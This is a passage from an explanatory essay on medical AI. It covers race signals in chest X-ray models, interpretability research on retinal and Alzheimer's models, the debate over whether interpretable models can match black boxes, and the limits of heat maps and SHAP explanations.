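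A model built to find disease might use this signal without anyone noticing. Suppose pneumonia is equally common in Black and White patients, but the reports that supply the training labels miss more of it in Black patients. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it will match the labels better by giving a Black patient a lower score than a White patient with identical lungs. If it scores the White patient 0.52 and the Black patient 0.47, and the threshold is 0.5, it flags only the White patient. A radiologist looking at the X-ray might catch that missed pneumonia but not the pattern behind it, because she can't see race in the images.

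Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had already found that chest X-ray models wrongly cleared Black and female patients more often than others. Banerjee and colleagues then tested a network they had trained only to detect disease. With a new final layer for predicting race, its AUC for Black patients was 0.86. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that models appear to use race to produce different results for different groups. Their experiments show only that the networks contain information about race, and a network's diagnoses may not depend on all the information it contains.

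### What later work found about the race signal

Some of the signal comes from how hospitals take X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) reports that technical settings affect how well a model recognises race. One is the view, which differs between patients who stand at a fixed machine and sick patients X-rayed in bed. Choosing a separate threshold for each view reduced the gap in missed disease between racial groups. Lotter's results cast doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that two of their hospitals took X-rays the same way whatever the patient's race.

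Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the anatomy and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. These counts were enough to predict race. Duffy and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, could predict age and sex well from heart ultrasounds but not race, and their limited success on race did not carry over well to another institution. They think their network was recognising characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in the data. These findings make a hidden biological marker of race less likely, but nobody has fully explained how AI can predict race from chest X-rays.

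Researchers also disagree about whether diagnostic models use a patient's race. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 study in which the models that were best at predicting race, sex and age also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Models that used race as a shortcut would be expected to show this pattern, but the finding is only a correlation. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a model trained on X-rays and their written reports missed disease more often in Black and female patients, and that it had larger gaps between groups than radiologists did.

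*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), however, cites work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which such gaps tended to disappear once the groups were matched for age, sex and disease. A network trained on chest disease also held about as much information on race as one trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little. Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment used one frontal X-ray per patient, and a disease model predicted race with an AUC of only 0.62 at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered that to 0.59 and hardly changed the model's accuracy on disease (0.738 compared with 0.742).

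The largest comparison so far, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), points to a simpler fault. The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models and tested them at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But some groups had higher scores overall, so a shared threshold gave them more false alarms. The false-alarm rate differed significantly between groups for 107 of the models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease in question, and for 54 at the other. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases.

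If that holds elsewhere, a hospital might prevent much of the harm by changing thresholds, without retraining the model or finding out where the signal comes from. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. A hospital that sets thresholds by race would also have to justify treating two patients with the same score differently.

### Turning a hidden signal into knowledge

A heat map for the retinal models shows where a signal is but not what it is. Poplin and colleagues' maps for predicting sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. An ophthalmologist who looks at the disc still doesn't know what differs there between men and women.

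Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to answer that by altering the images. They first trained a model to predict something, such as the patient's sex. They then trained an image generator to redraw each photograph so that it looked like the original and got the same prediction. They changed the generator's thousands of internal settings one at a time to find the ones that changed the prediction most. For each of those, they made pairs of images of the same eye, with the setting turned up in one and down in the other, and asked a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists what had changed.

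Some of the answers matched textbook medicine. Wider retinal veins made the model more likely to predict that someone smoked, and narrower arteries made it more likely to predict high blood pressure. The model was also more likely to predict that someone was male when the deeper blood vessels showed more clearly in the photograph, but earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel wondered whether the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

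Other features had nothing to do with disease. In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner made the model more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Women of childbearing age often have low haemoglobin, and the model had presumably learned to use make-up to identify them. A doctor who knew only the model's score could not have guessed this, and the score might have been quite accurate in that clinic. But pale eyelid edges went with poorly controlled diabetes, which could be a real discovery, since diabetes may affect the oil glands there. People have to do further studies to tell which features are related to disease, because the method can't. For some features, the experts could not even describe what had changed.

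Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a more recent attempt with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Goodfire, a company that develops methods for inspecting AI models, broke the model's internal activity into simpler components and traced which ones drove its diagnoses. Nine components had most of the influence on the diagnoses, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to chemical tags on DNA, but not to fragment length.

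Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. It built a small interpretable model from 11 measurements of fragment length, which had an AUC of 0.78 on people from a separate study. A similar model based on the chemical tags had an AUC of only 0.55. But the test included just 25 people, and the study that supplied the training data had 81. The confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which is excellent. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could also reflect how the laboratories handled the samples. The idea is still a hypothesis, but it is worth testing in a larger group, and researchers might not have thought of it without examining how the model worked.

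### Acting on a signal nobody can see

Defenders of black boxes can fairly say that EAGLE's clinicians would have missed the extra diagnoses if they had been required to confirm every result by eye. Requiring some independent test would not have prevented those diagnoses, because the clinicians used one anyway. Chan's co-pilot exception is reasonable if "confirm" can mean an ultrasound as well as a second look, but much too strict if it means only a second look.

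Atrial fibrillation is a harder case because testing for it can lead to overdiagnosis. Doctors often treat the condition with blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding, and a few short episodes that only a monitor would catch may not be dangerous enough to justify that risk. In the Danish LOOP trial, published in 2021, doctors implanted heart monitors in some older people and found atrial fibrillation in about 32% of them, compared with 12% of people who had usual care. Many more of the monitored group started blood thinners. They had somewhat fewer strokes, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Using AI to choose whom to monitor could improve on these results, or it could find more of the episodes that don't need treatment. Noseworthy's study doesn't show which, because it counted diagnoses and not strokes.

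With a cancer forecast there is nothing to confirm at the time, so the case for acting depends on what the doctor proposes to do. An extra scan for a woman with a high score is a modest step, though it may find a harmless cancer that she then has treated. Removing a healthy breast because of the score would need far stronger evidence, such as a trial in which women who received their scores lived longer. (What to tell a patient about a risk that no one can point to is a separate problem.)

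Testing the patient again would not reveal harm from a model's use of a signal such as race, because the patient's own results can look ordinary. Detecting the harm requires an audit that compares the model's errors between groups, which no clinician can do from a single X-ray.

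## Whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes

London's charge of "lethal prejudice" holds only if choosing an interpretable model means giving up accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues point out that this side of the debate, like much of the literature on AI, assumes that it does. They quote the American defence research agency DARPA, which in 2016 described "an inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability.

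The best-known reply comes from Cynthia Rudin, who builds interpretable models at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she called it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. She accepts that neural networks do much better on images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. She also points out that DARPA's chart of the trade-off was not based on data. At the time, she had worked on many high-stakes problems and had not found one that needed a black box.

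She also argues that interpretability can make a model more accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped more, because the team could find faulty records and false assumptions of their own.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin's explanation for why accurate interpretable models should exist takes its name from *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in data analysis, where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that satisfy

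error on the training data ≤ lowest error any model achieves + a small margin

If the best model misdiagnoses 10% of the training patients and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misdiagnoses 11% or fewer.

A few thousand patient records are not enough to identify one model as correct, so the set of models that predict about equally well is often large. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read. Semenova and colleagues prove that it must include one if simple functions can approximate the complex ones closely enough. The set is difficult to measure directly, but they suggest that it is probably large when several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset. In that case, searching for a simple model is worthwhile.

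The same sign is less encouraging for images, where neural networks beat simpler methods by a wide margin. Rudin answers in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, that some networks that work by comparing cases have matched the accuracy of their unrestricted versions, so some of the best image models are interpretable too.

Equally accurate interpretable models can also disagree with each other, which is awkward for her argument. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), models that show the effect of each input as a curve can have similar accuracy but clearly different curves. A doctor who reads one model learns how it works, but another might have given a different account of the same patients.

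### Two models a doctor can read

Doctors have long used points scores to estimate a patient's risk. CURB-65, introduced in 2003 for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. In the original study, about 1.5% of patients with no more than one point died within 30 days, compared with 9% of those with two points and 22% of those with three or more. A clear-headed 70-year-old who breathes 32 times a minute, with normal urea and blood pressure, scores two, so her risk is about 9%. Her doctor can work this out without a computer and see what would change it.

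People have usually put such scores together partly by trial and error. Rudin and Berk Ustun wrote a program, RiskSLIM, that searches for the best one. It considers whole-number points from −10 to 10 for each factor and minimises

average error on the training patients + penalty × number of factors used

The penalty keeps the score short, because a factor has to reduce the error by more than the penalty to be worth including.

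Points scores are crude at the cut-offs. CURB-65 treats a patient of 64 like one of 20, and a patient of 65 like one of 95. A generalised additive model replaces the cut-offs with curves:

ln(risk ÷ (1 − risk)) = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + … + f₁₂(age, breathing rate) + …

The left-hand side is the risk converted to log odds, which can be any number, so the model can add up the contributions. Each f with a single input is a curve that a doctor can see on a graph. The height of the age curve at the patient's age, for example, is the amount age adds to the total. The few terms with two inputs appear as coloured maps. The training program fits the single curves first, then adds the pairs that best account for the remaining error. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

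Here is the sum for a 45-year-old woman with pneumonia and a history of asthma. The constant corresponds to an average risk of 10%, the figure for age comes from a published model, and the other figures are invented.

| Part of the sum | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −2.32 |

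Her risk of dying is 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.32), or 9%. A doctor reading the table would question the asthma line, because a lung disease should not make pneumonia less dangerous.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The published model contained that mistake. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

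The project also tried a system that wrote out what it learned as rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

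Nobody could read the neural networks, but the researchers were sure that the networks had learned from the same data that asthma was protective. They could have corrected this, for instance by deleting asthma from the records and retraining, but they worried that the networks might contain other such patterns that no one knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually prompt care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project therefore chose a logistic regression model. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

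Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained additive models on another of the project's datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. They compared the additive models with random forests and boosted trees, two methods that combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow the result.

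| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, which was easy to see on the graph. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. For the 45-year-old woman, deleting the term would raise her predicted risk from 9% to 12%, and changing it from −0.30 to +0.30 would raise the risk to 15%. A hospital that admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would send her home under the original model but admit her under either corrected version.

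In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. The original researchers had not noticed either pattern, although they had chosen their model for being readable. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which apparently stood for any normal value.

London cites this case, writing that the neural network was more accurate than the alternatives and that its treatment of asthma led Caruana and his colleagues to prefer less accurate but more transparent models. That fits the decision in the 1990s, but not the 2015 results, where the most accurate model in the pneumonia column is interpretable. The table omits the neural network, but according to the text its AUC is about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on this dataset. That would make it roughly 0.863, or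 0.006 higher than the AUC of the additive model with pairs. A 2017 summary of a talk by Caruana, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the two as equally accurate. About 470 of the test patients probably died, which leaves each AUC uncertain by around 0.02 either way, so a gap of 0.006 is little evidence of a real difference.

London's main reply, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that the model correctly answered the question its data could answer, namely who dies under existing care. Everyone's outcome in those records depends partly on treatment. If the data had included who went to intensive care, he says, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without that care. He thinks the case shows why hospitals should use a model only for the decision researchers have tested it on. Caruana accepts part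 of this. In his slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

They still differ over how people would discover that a model predicts the wrong thing. A test on held-out patients would not reveal it, because the asthma pattern holds for them too, and correcting the model would probably lower its score. External validation would also miss it if the other hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. London's prospective trial would reveal it, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home because of the model's predictions. Looking at a graph is much safer, but it exposes only patterns that strike somebody as wrong. For example, few readers would question a curve that rises with age, even if doctors' treatment of the very old had exaggerated the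 effect.

### Health records

In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a diagnosis or an outcome. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two methods did equally well on average. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval would put machine learning's AUC between about 0.71 and 0.78. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning did better, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 against 0.75. Comparisons counted as high risk if, for example, the study was unclear about how it tested the models or gave the two methods different information about the patients.

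The review is good evidence that published advantages for black boxes often came from poor comparisons. But half of the studies had about 1,250 patients or fewer, too few for a complex model to reach its full accuracy. Also, some of the machine learning models were single decision trees, which people can read.

Machine learning for tabular data has improved since then. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets from many fields by Elo rating, as in chess. The best entry, a neural network, scored 1,569 and the best linear model 919, which implies that the network would beat the linear model on about 98% of datasets. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 31% lower than the linear model's. If the linear model's AUC were 0.80, the best method's would be about 0.86.

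The leaders are now mostly models like TabPFN, which its developers trained in advance on artificial tables. Given the records of past patients with known outcomes and the record of a new patient, it returns a prediction without further training. It is even harder to follow than an ordinary network because each prediction depends on all the past patients at once. Its developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks a version of it first on TabArena, while a table in *TabAbax* (2026) ranks a rival, Kumo-Tabular, above the standard version.

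These rankings are weaker evidence about medicine than they appear. A linear model is the most rigid kind of interpretable model, so its loss of accuracy overstates what an additive model would lose. Health records also differ from most tabular data. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), a benchmark that has not yet been peer-reviewed, compared methods on small and large sets of medical records. Logistic regression's AUC was within 0.016 of TabPFN's on eight of nine smaller datasets, but 0.13 lower on a kidney dataset. On large intensive-care databases, models like TabPFN did relatively worse, and several neural networks ranked below logistic regression. Boosted trees remained among the strongest methods.

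Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, also found that boosted trees did better than TabPFN-3 on two intensive-care databases, with AUCs of 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. This doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate, since boosted trees are black boxes too. Another of their results is closer to Rudin's point. When they replaced half of the processing layers in eight models like TabPFN with a single linear step, the median loss of AUC was at most 0.002. Most of the complexity in those layers therefore added little accuracy, although removing it did not make the models easier to interpret.

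When an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, it is usually because several inputs matter in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when such interactions dominate the data, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. An additive model with one curve per input and terms for a few pairs of inputs can't represent a risk that exists only when a patient is old, feverish and taking a certain drug.

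A black box may also seem more accurate because the developer tried the wrong interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven general datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding cases without raising false alarms. On one dataset, boosted trees, a black box, scored 0.974, while logistic regression, an interpretable model, scored only 0.358. But a single decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932, and the researchers' own interpretable neural network scored 0.955.

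For predictions from health records, Rudin is mostly right, and London's premise often barely applies. The kidney dataset shows why developers have to compare the models' accuracy each time, since a loss of 0.13 in AUC could mean many missed patients.

### Mammograms, knee X-rays and brain waves

A doctor can't interpret a single pixel, so a photograph has no meaningful inputs to put in a points score. An interpretable image model has to find larger features that she can recognise.

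Mirai, a neural network published in 2021, predicts breast cancer from a mammogram up to five years ahead. In 2024 Jon Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, published an interpretable counterpart, AsymMirai. It uses Mirai's early layers to turn each part of the image into numbers. It then compares each part of the left breast with the matching part of the right, and bases its risk estimate on where they differ most. Radiologists also look for such asymmetries, and the model can mark their location on the image.

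The researchers tested both models on mammograms from about 82,000 women. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 and Mirai's was 0.84; for cancer within five years, they were 0.66 and 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant. AsymMirai's AUC over three years was 0.92 among women in whom it marked the same tissue year after year, but there were only 183 of them.

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing it with examples. During training, the network picks out small parts of training images that are typical of each class. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. A user can see which part of the image resembled which example. Rudin stresses that the network uses these comparisons to classify the image, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. In 2019 Chaofan Chen and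 colleagues, again including Rudin, tested prototype networks on photographs of 200 bird species. The prototype versions were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from, and some were slightly more accurate.

In 2024 Alina Barnett and colleagues reported a prototype network that recognises harmful patterns in the brain waves of critically ill patients. The network shows a doctor similar recordings from earlier patients that experts had classified, and it did better than the corresponding black box.

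A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for findings that people have named in advance, then makes a diagnosis from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, slightly less than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On bird photographs, a concept model did worse, misclassifying about 20% of images compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

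A doctor can also correct a concept model. If it reports a bone spur where she sees none, she can change that score and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues supplied the right answers for two of the ten findings, the typical error fell to about 0.3.

| Interpretable model | Task | Result | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymMirai | Breast cancer within five years | AUC 0.66 | AUC 0.71 |
| Prototype network | Bird species | At most 3.5 points less accurate | – |
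| Prototype network | Patterns in brain waves | More accurate | – |
| Concept bottleneck | Grade of knee arthritis | Typical error 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Concept bottleneck | Bird species | 20% wrong | 17.5% wrong |

The accuracy gaps are smaller than DARPA's "inherent tension" suggests, and sometimes there is no gap. But the people who built the interpretable models ran these comparisons, which cover only a handful of tasks. Doctors also already grade arthritis from findings very like the knee model's ten, an advantage that models for other diseases may not have.

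### Whether doctors can read them

AsymMirai can show a radiologist where the two breasts differ, but it compares numbers from Mirai's early layers, which nobody can interpret. She can check whether the marked tissue looks suspicious. If it looks normal to her, she cannot tell why the model marked it, much as the ophthalmologist could not tell why the heat map highlighted ordinary retina.

Prototype networks have a related problem, because images that a network scores as similar may not look similar to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make a network match a bird's belly to a prototype of a head. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation, including prototypes, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust the models' answers but did not let them tell right answers from wrong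 ones. The participants were not doctors and the images were not medical, so specialists might do better with scans they know well.

A doctor can read a concept model's findings but can't be sure that each score measures what its name suggests. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the scores can carry extra information about the diagnosis. The score for "bone spur" might be 0.71 or 0.74 for reasons unrelated to spurs, and the second stage can learn to use the difference. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent much of this but may reduce accuracy.

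Concept models have a deeper problem with signals that no human can see. Developers have to name the findings the model uses and usually label them in thousands of images, which they can't do for whatever reveals a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. A strict concept model would therefore lose the information that makes some black boxes valuable. Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough, an interpretable model might find it too. This seems to have happened with Goodfire's small model for Alzheimer's disease, but Goodfire needed the black box to find the pattern first.

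A model of tabular data can also be readable in principle but too large to check in practice. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, each with its own graph. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each one affects the patient in question. For one patient, the top four were all counts of past hospital stays. Sorting helps explain a single prediction, but a doctor is unlikely to check 4,000 graphs for another error like the asthma rule.

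### What a fair comparison needs

Many comparisons favour one kind of model by testing it against a weak example of the other. Rudin questions the fairness of comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are inaccurate. It is also unfair to compare a carefully designed interpretable model with an untuned neural network. Both models should have the same patients, the same inputs and similar effort from their developers. Effort matters because short, readable models can be hard to find. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and those that aimed for the shortest models took significantly longer to train.

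Developers should compare a black box with several interpretable models, because it might be 0.10 better than logistic regression but only 0.01 better than an additive model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model, and only then something more complex, measuring how much accuracy each step adds.

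The patients should include some from hospitals that supplied no training data. A black box may owe part of its lead to a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks did when they recognised the hospital, and that part would disappear elsewhere. Interpretable models need the same test, since the simpler COVID-19 models that DeGrave and his colleagues tried did not generalise any better than the complex one. The researchers should also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold doctors would use, because two models with the same AUC can miss different numbers of patients there.

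Finally, experts should read and correct the interpretable model before researchers compare it with a black box, because the chance to correct it is one of the main reasons for choosing it. But the asthma case shows that correction can lower a model's score on existing records while making it safer to use. To measure that gain in safety, researchers have to compare what happens to patients whose doctors use each model.

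Rudin proposed a legal ban on black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggested a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. London could accept the milder rule without giving up any of his premises. A hospital could use the report to see how many extra patients the black box finds, if any.

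## Explanations added to a black box after the fact

A hospital that chooses a black box because it finds more cases can still ask for an explanation of each result. Developers can supply a heat map of the image, a breakdown of how each item in the patient's record affected her estimated risk, or, if the system is a language model, a written rationale. None of these fully explains what the model did, and people disagree about whether a partial or approximate explanation helps doctors or misleads them.

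### Heat maps

A common kind of heat map colours the pixels that most affect the network's score. The software keeps the network's weights fixed and calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses nearly the same calculation to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Another method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

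If the map is accurate, a doctor can infer that the score depended on the coloured area, but not what about that area mattered. Cinà and colleagues point out that when a map highlights a kidney, she can't be sure the model recognised a kidney. Rudin shows two maps made from one photograph of a Siberian husky. One is supposed to show the evidence that the animal is a husky and the other that it is a flute, but they look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever label is being explained. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity.

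Some maps are not even accurate. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. The network could no longer recognise anything, so the maps should have changed completely. The simple brightness method's maps did change, but some more elaborate methods still produced a neat outline of the object. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that this result supports the critics. If a doctor trusts a map because it neatly outlines a tumour, that map might look much the same even if the model had learned nothing.

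### SHAP values

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a popular method for explaining models that use health records. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the partners. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, adds the facts about a patient one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change depends on the order in which the facts are added, SHAP averages each fact's effect over all possible orders.

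Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis from fever and low blood pressure. Its average prediction is 5%. For one patient, it predicts 9% given only her fever, 11% given only her low blood pressure, and 25% given both.

| Order | Added by fever | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 9 − 5 = 4 points | 25 − 9 = 16 points |
| Blood pressure first | 25 − 11 = 14 points | 11 − 5 = 6 points |
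| Average (SHAP value) | 9 points | 11 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 20 points, the difference between her prediction and the average. But if the model didn't know about the fever, its prediction would be 14 points lower, not 9 points lower as a doctor might think from reading "fever: 9 points". The drop is larger because the model predicts a much higher risk from the two signs together than from either alone, and one number for each sign can't show that.

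With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, so the software usually has to estimate the average. It also has to estimate what the model would predict without a fact, often by filling in values from other patients. This can produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that gives harmless-looking predictions only for impossible patients, which would hide what it does with real ones. Cinà and colleagues mention this weakness and the recommended remedy of keeping unrealistic patients out of the calculation.

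SHAP has one clear advantage over a heat map because it attributes a prediction to named inputs that a doctor understands, such as asthma. If it had been applied to the neural networks that predicted deaths from pneumonia, it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor would have objected. But the doctor would still have had to work out that patients with asthma died less often because they received intensive care.

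### Why critics distrust them

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. The argument is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but less so for explanations of one result. Nobody could take in a decision tree with 100,000 endpoints, but a patient might reach her endpoint through 17 questions, and a list of her answers would be a short and completely accurate explanation of her result. Neural networks don't offer such a path, because a large share of the weights affects every score. A short explanation of a neural network's result therefore has to leave things out, though it need not say anything false.

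Rudin also argues that a doctor can't trust an explanation method that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. Most diagnostic tests would fail that standard too, but researchers can check a test against a biopsy, while, as Cinà and colleagues concede, there is no obvious ground truth for an explanation. Even an explanation method that always agreed with the black box could misdescribe how it reaches its answers. In Rudin's example, journalists approximated COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. But COMPAS may have used age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, and not race itself.

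Boris Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), worry that an explanation gives a doctor the false impression that she understands the black box's result, which she still acts on. They call this "ersatz understanding". Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and others in which explanations containing no information produced about as much trust as real ones. A doctor's sense that she understands a result is therefore poor evidence that she does.

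The best-known critique in medicine is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021). They think these methods can be useful for studying a model's behaviour over many patients, but not for deciding about one, because the doctor can only use her intuition to judge whether the explanation makes sense. They prefer rigorous testing, including external validation, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use, a position close to London's.

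Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images. If SHAP picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons and, if they aren't, report a fault that may affect other patients. This answers part of the criticism. The doctor can check that the glucose was high, but the sepsis example shows that she may still misjudge how much it mattered.

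### What an approximation can still do

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, though they accept that these don't reproduce a model's reasoning. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a result would change with the patient's data has some causal understanding of the model. In 2021 Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that explanations helped people make such predictions. But their participants were members of the public working on tasks about predicting reoffending and the type of forest on a plot of land, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate, although they acknowledge that explanations have made performance worse in other experiments.

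They add that science is full of useful falsehoods. Physics students learn from frictionless surfaces, for example. But physicists know when friction matters, whereas doctors seldom know when a heat map will mislead them. Researchers can investigate this by planting a shortcut in the training images and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues did so in 2022 and found that explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect. But heat maps did lead DeGrave and his colleagues to the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

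The last part of the defence is that explanations help doctors justify their decisions. A heat map that highlights the lungs does little to justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, because the model may have responded to something irrelevant there. If the map highlights the metal token in the corner instead, doctors have good reason to doubt the diagnosis, at least until somebody covers the token and runs the model again. Heat maps are therefore more useful for raising doubts about a diagnosis than for resolving them. Hatherley and colleagues want doctors to combine the maps with information about the system's reliability, its training data and its makers, and don't claim that a map alone can justify a diagnosis.

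### Reasons to trust the makers

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) introduce the idea of explaining the makers, which they call an institutional explanation. It tells doctors what the developers were trying to achieve, how they involved the people who would use the system, which errors they most wanted to avoid, and how they will keep checking it. A doctor who knows that a skin cancer model learned mainly from photographs of light-skinned people has a reason not to rely on it for a dark-skinned patient, even without an explanation of any single result.

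Theunissen and Browning compare heat maps and accuracy figures to the consent form a patient signs before surgery. The form reassures her only because she already trusts the training, certification and oversight behind the surgeon. They also describe Google's use of its retinal model in ordinary clinics. The model had been about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs, but many of the clinics' photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre. It did much worse on those or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses. A heat map would not have revealed this in advance, but asking what photographs the developers had used might have.

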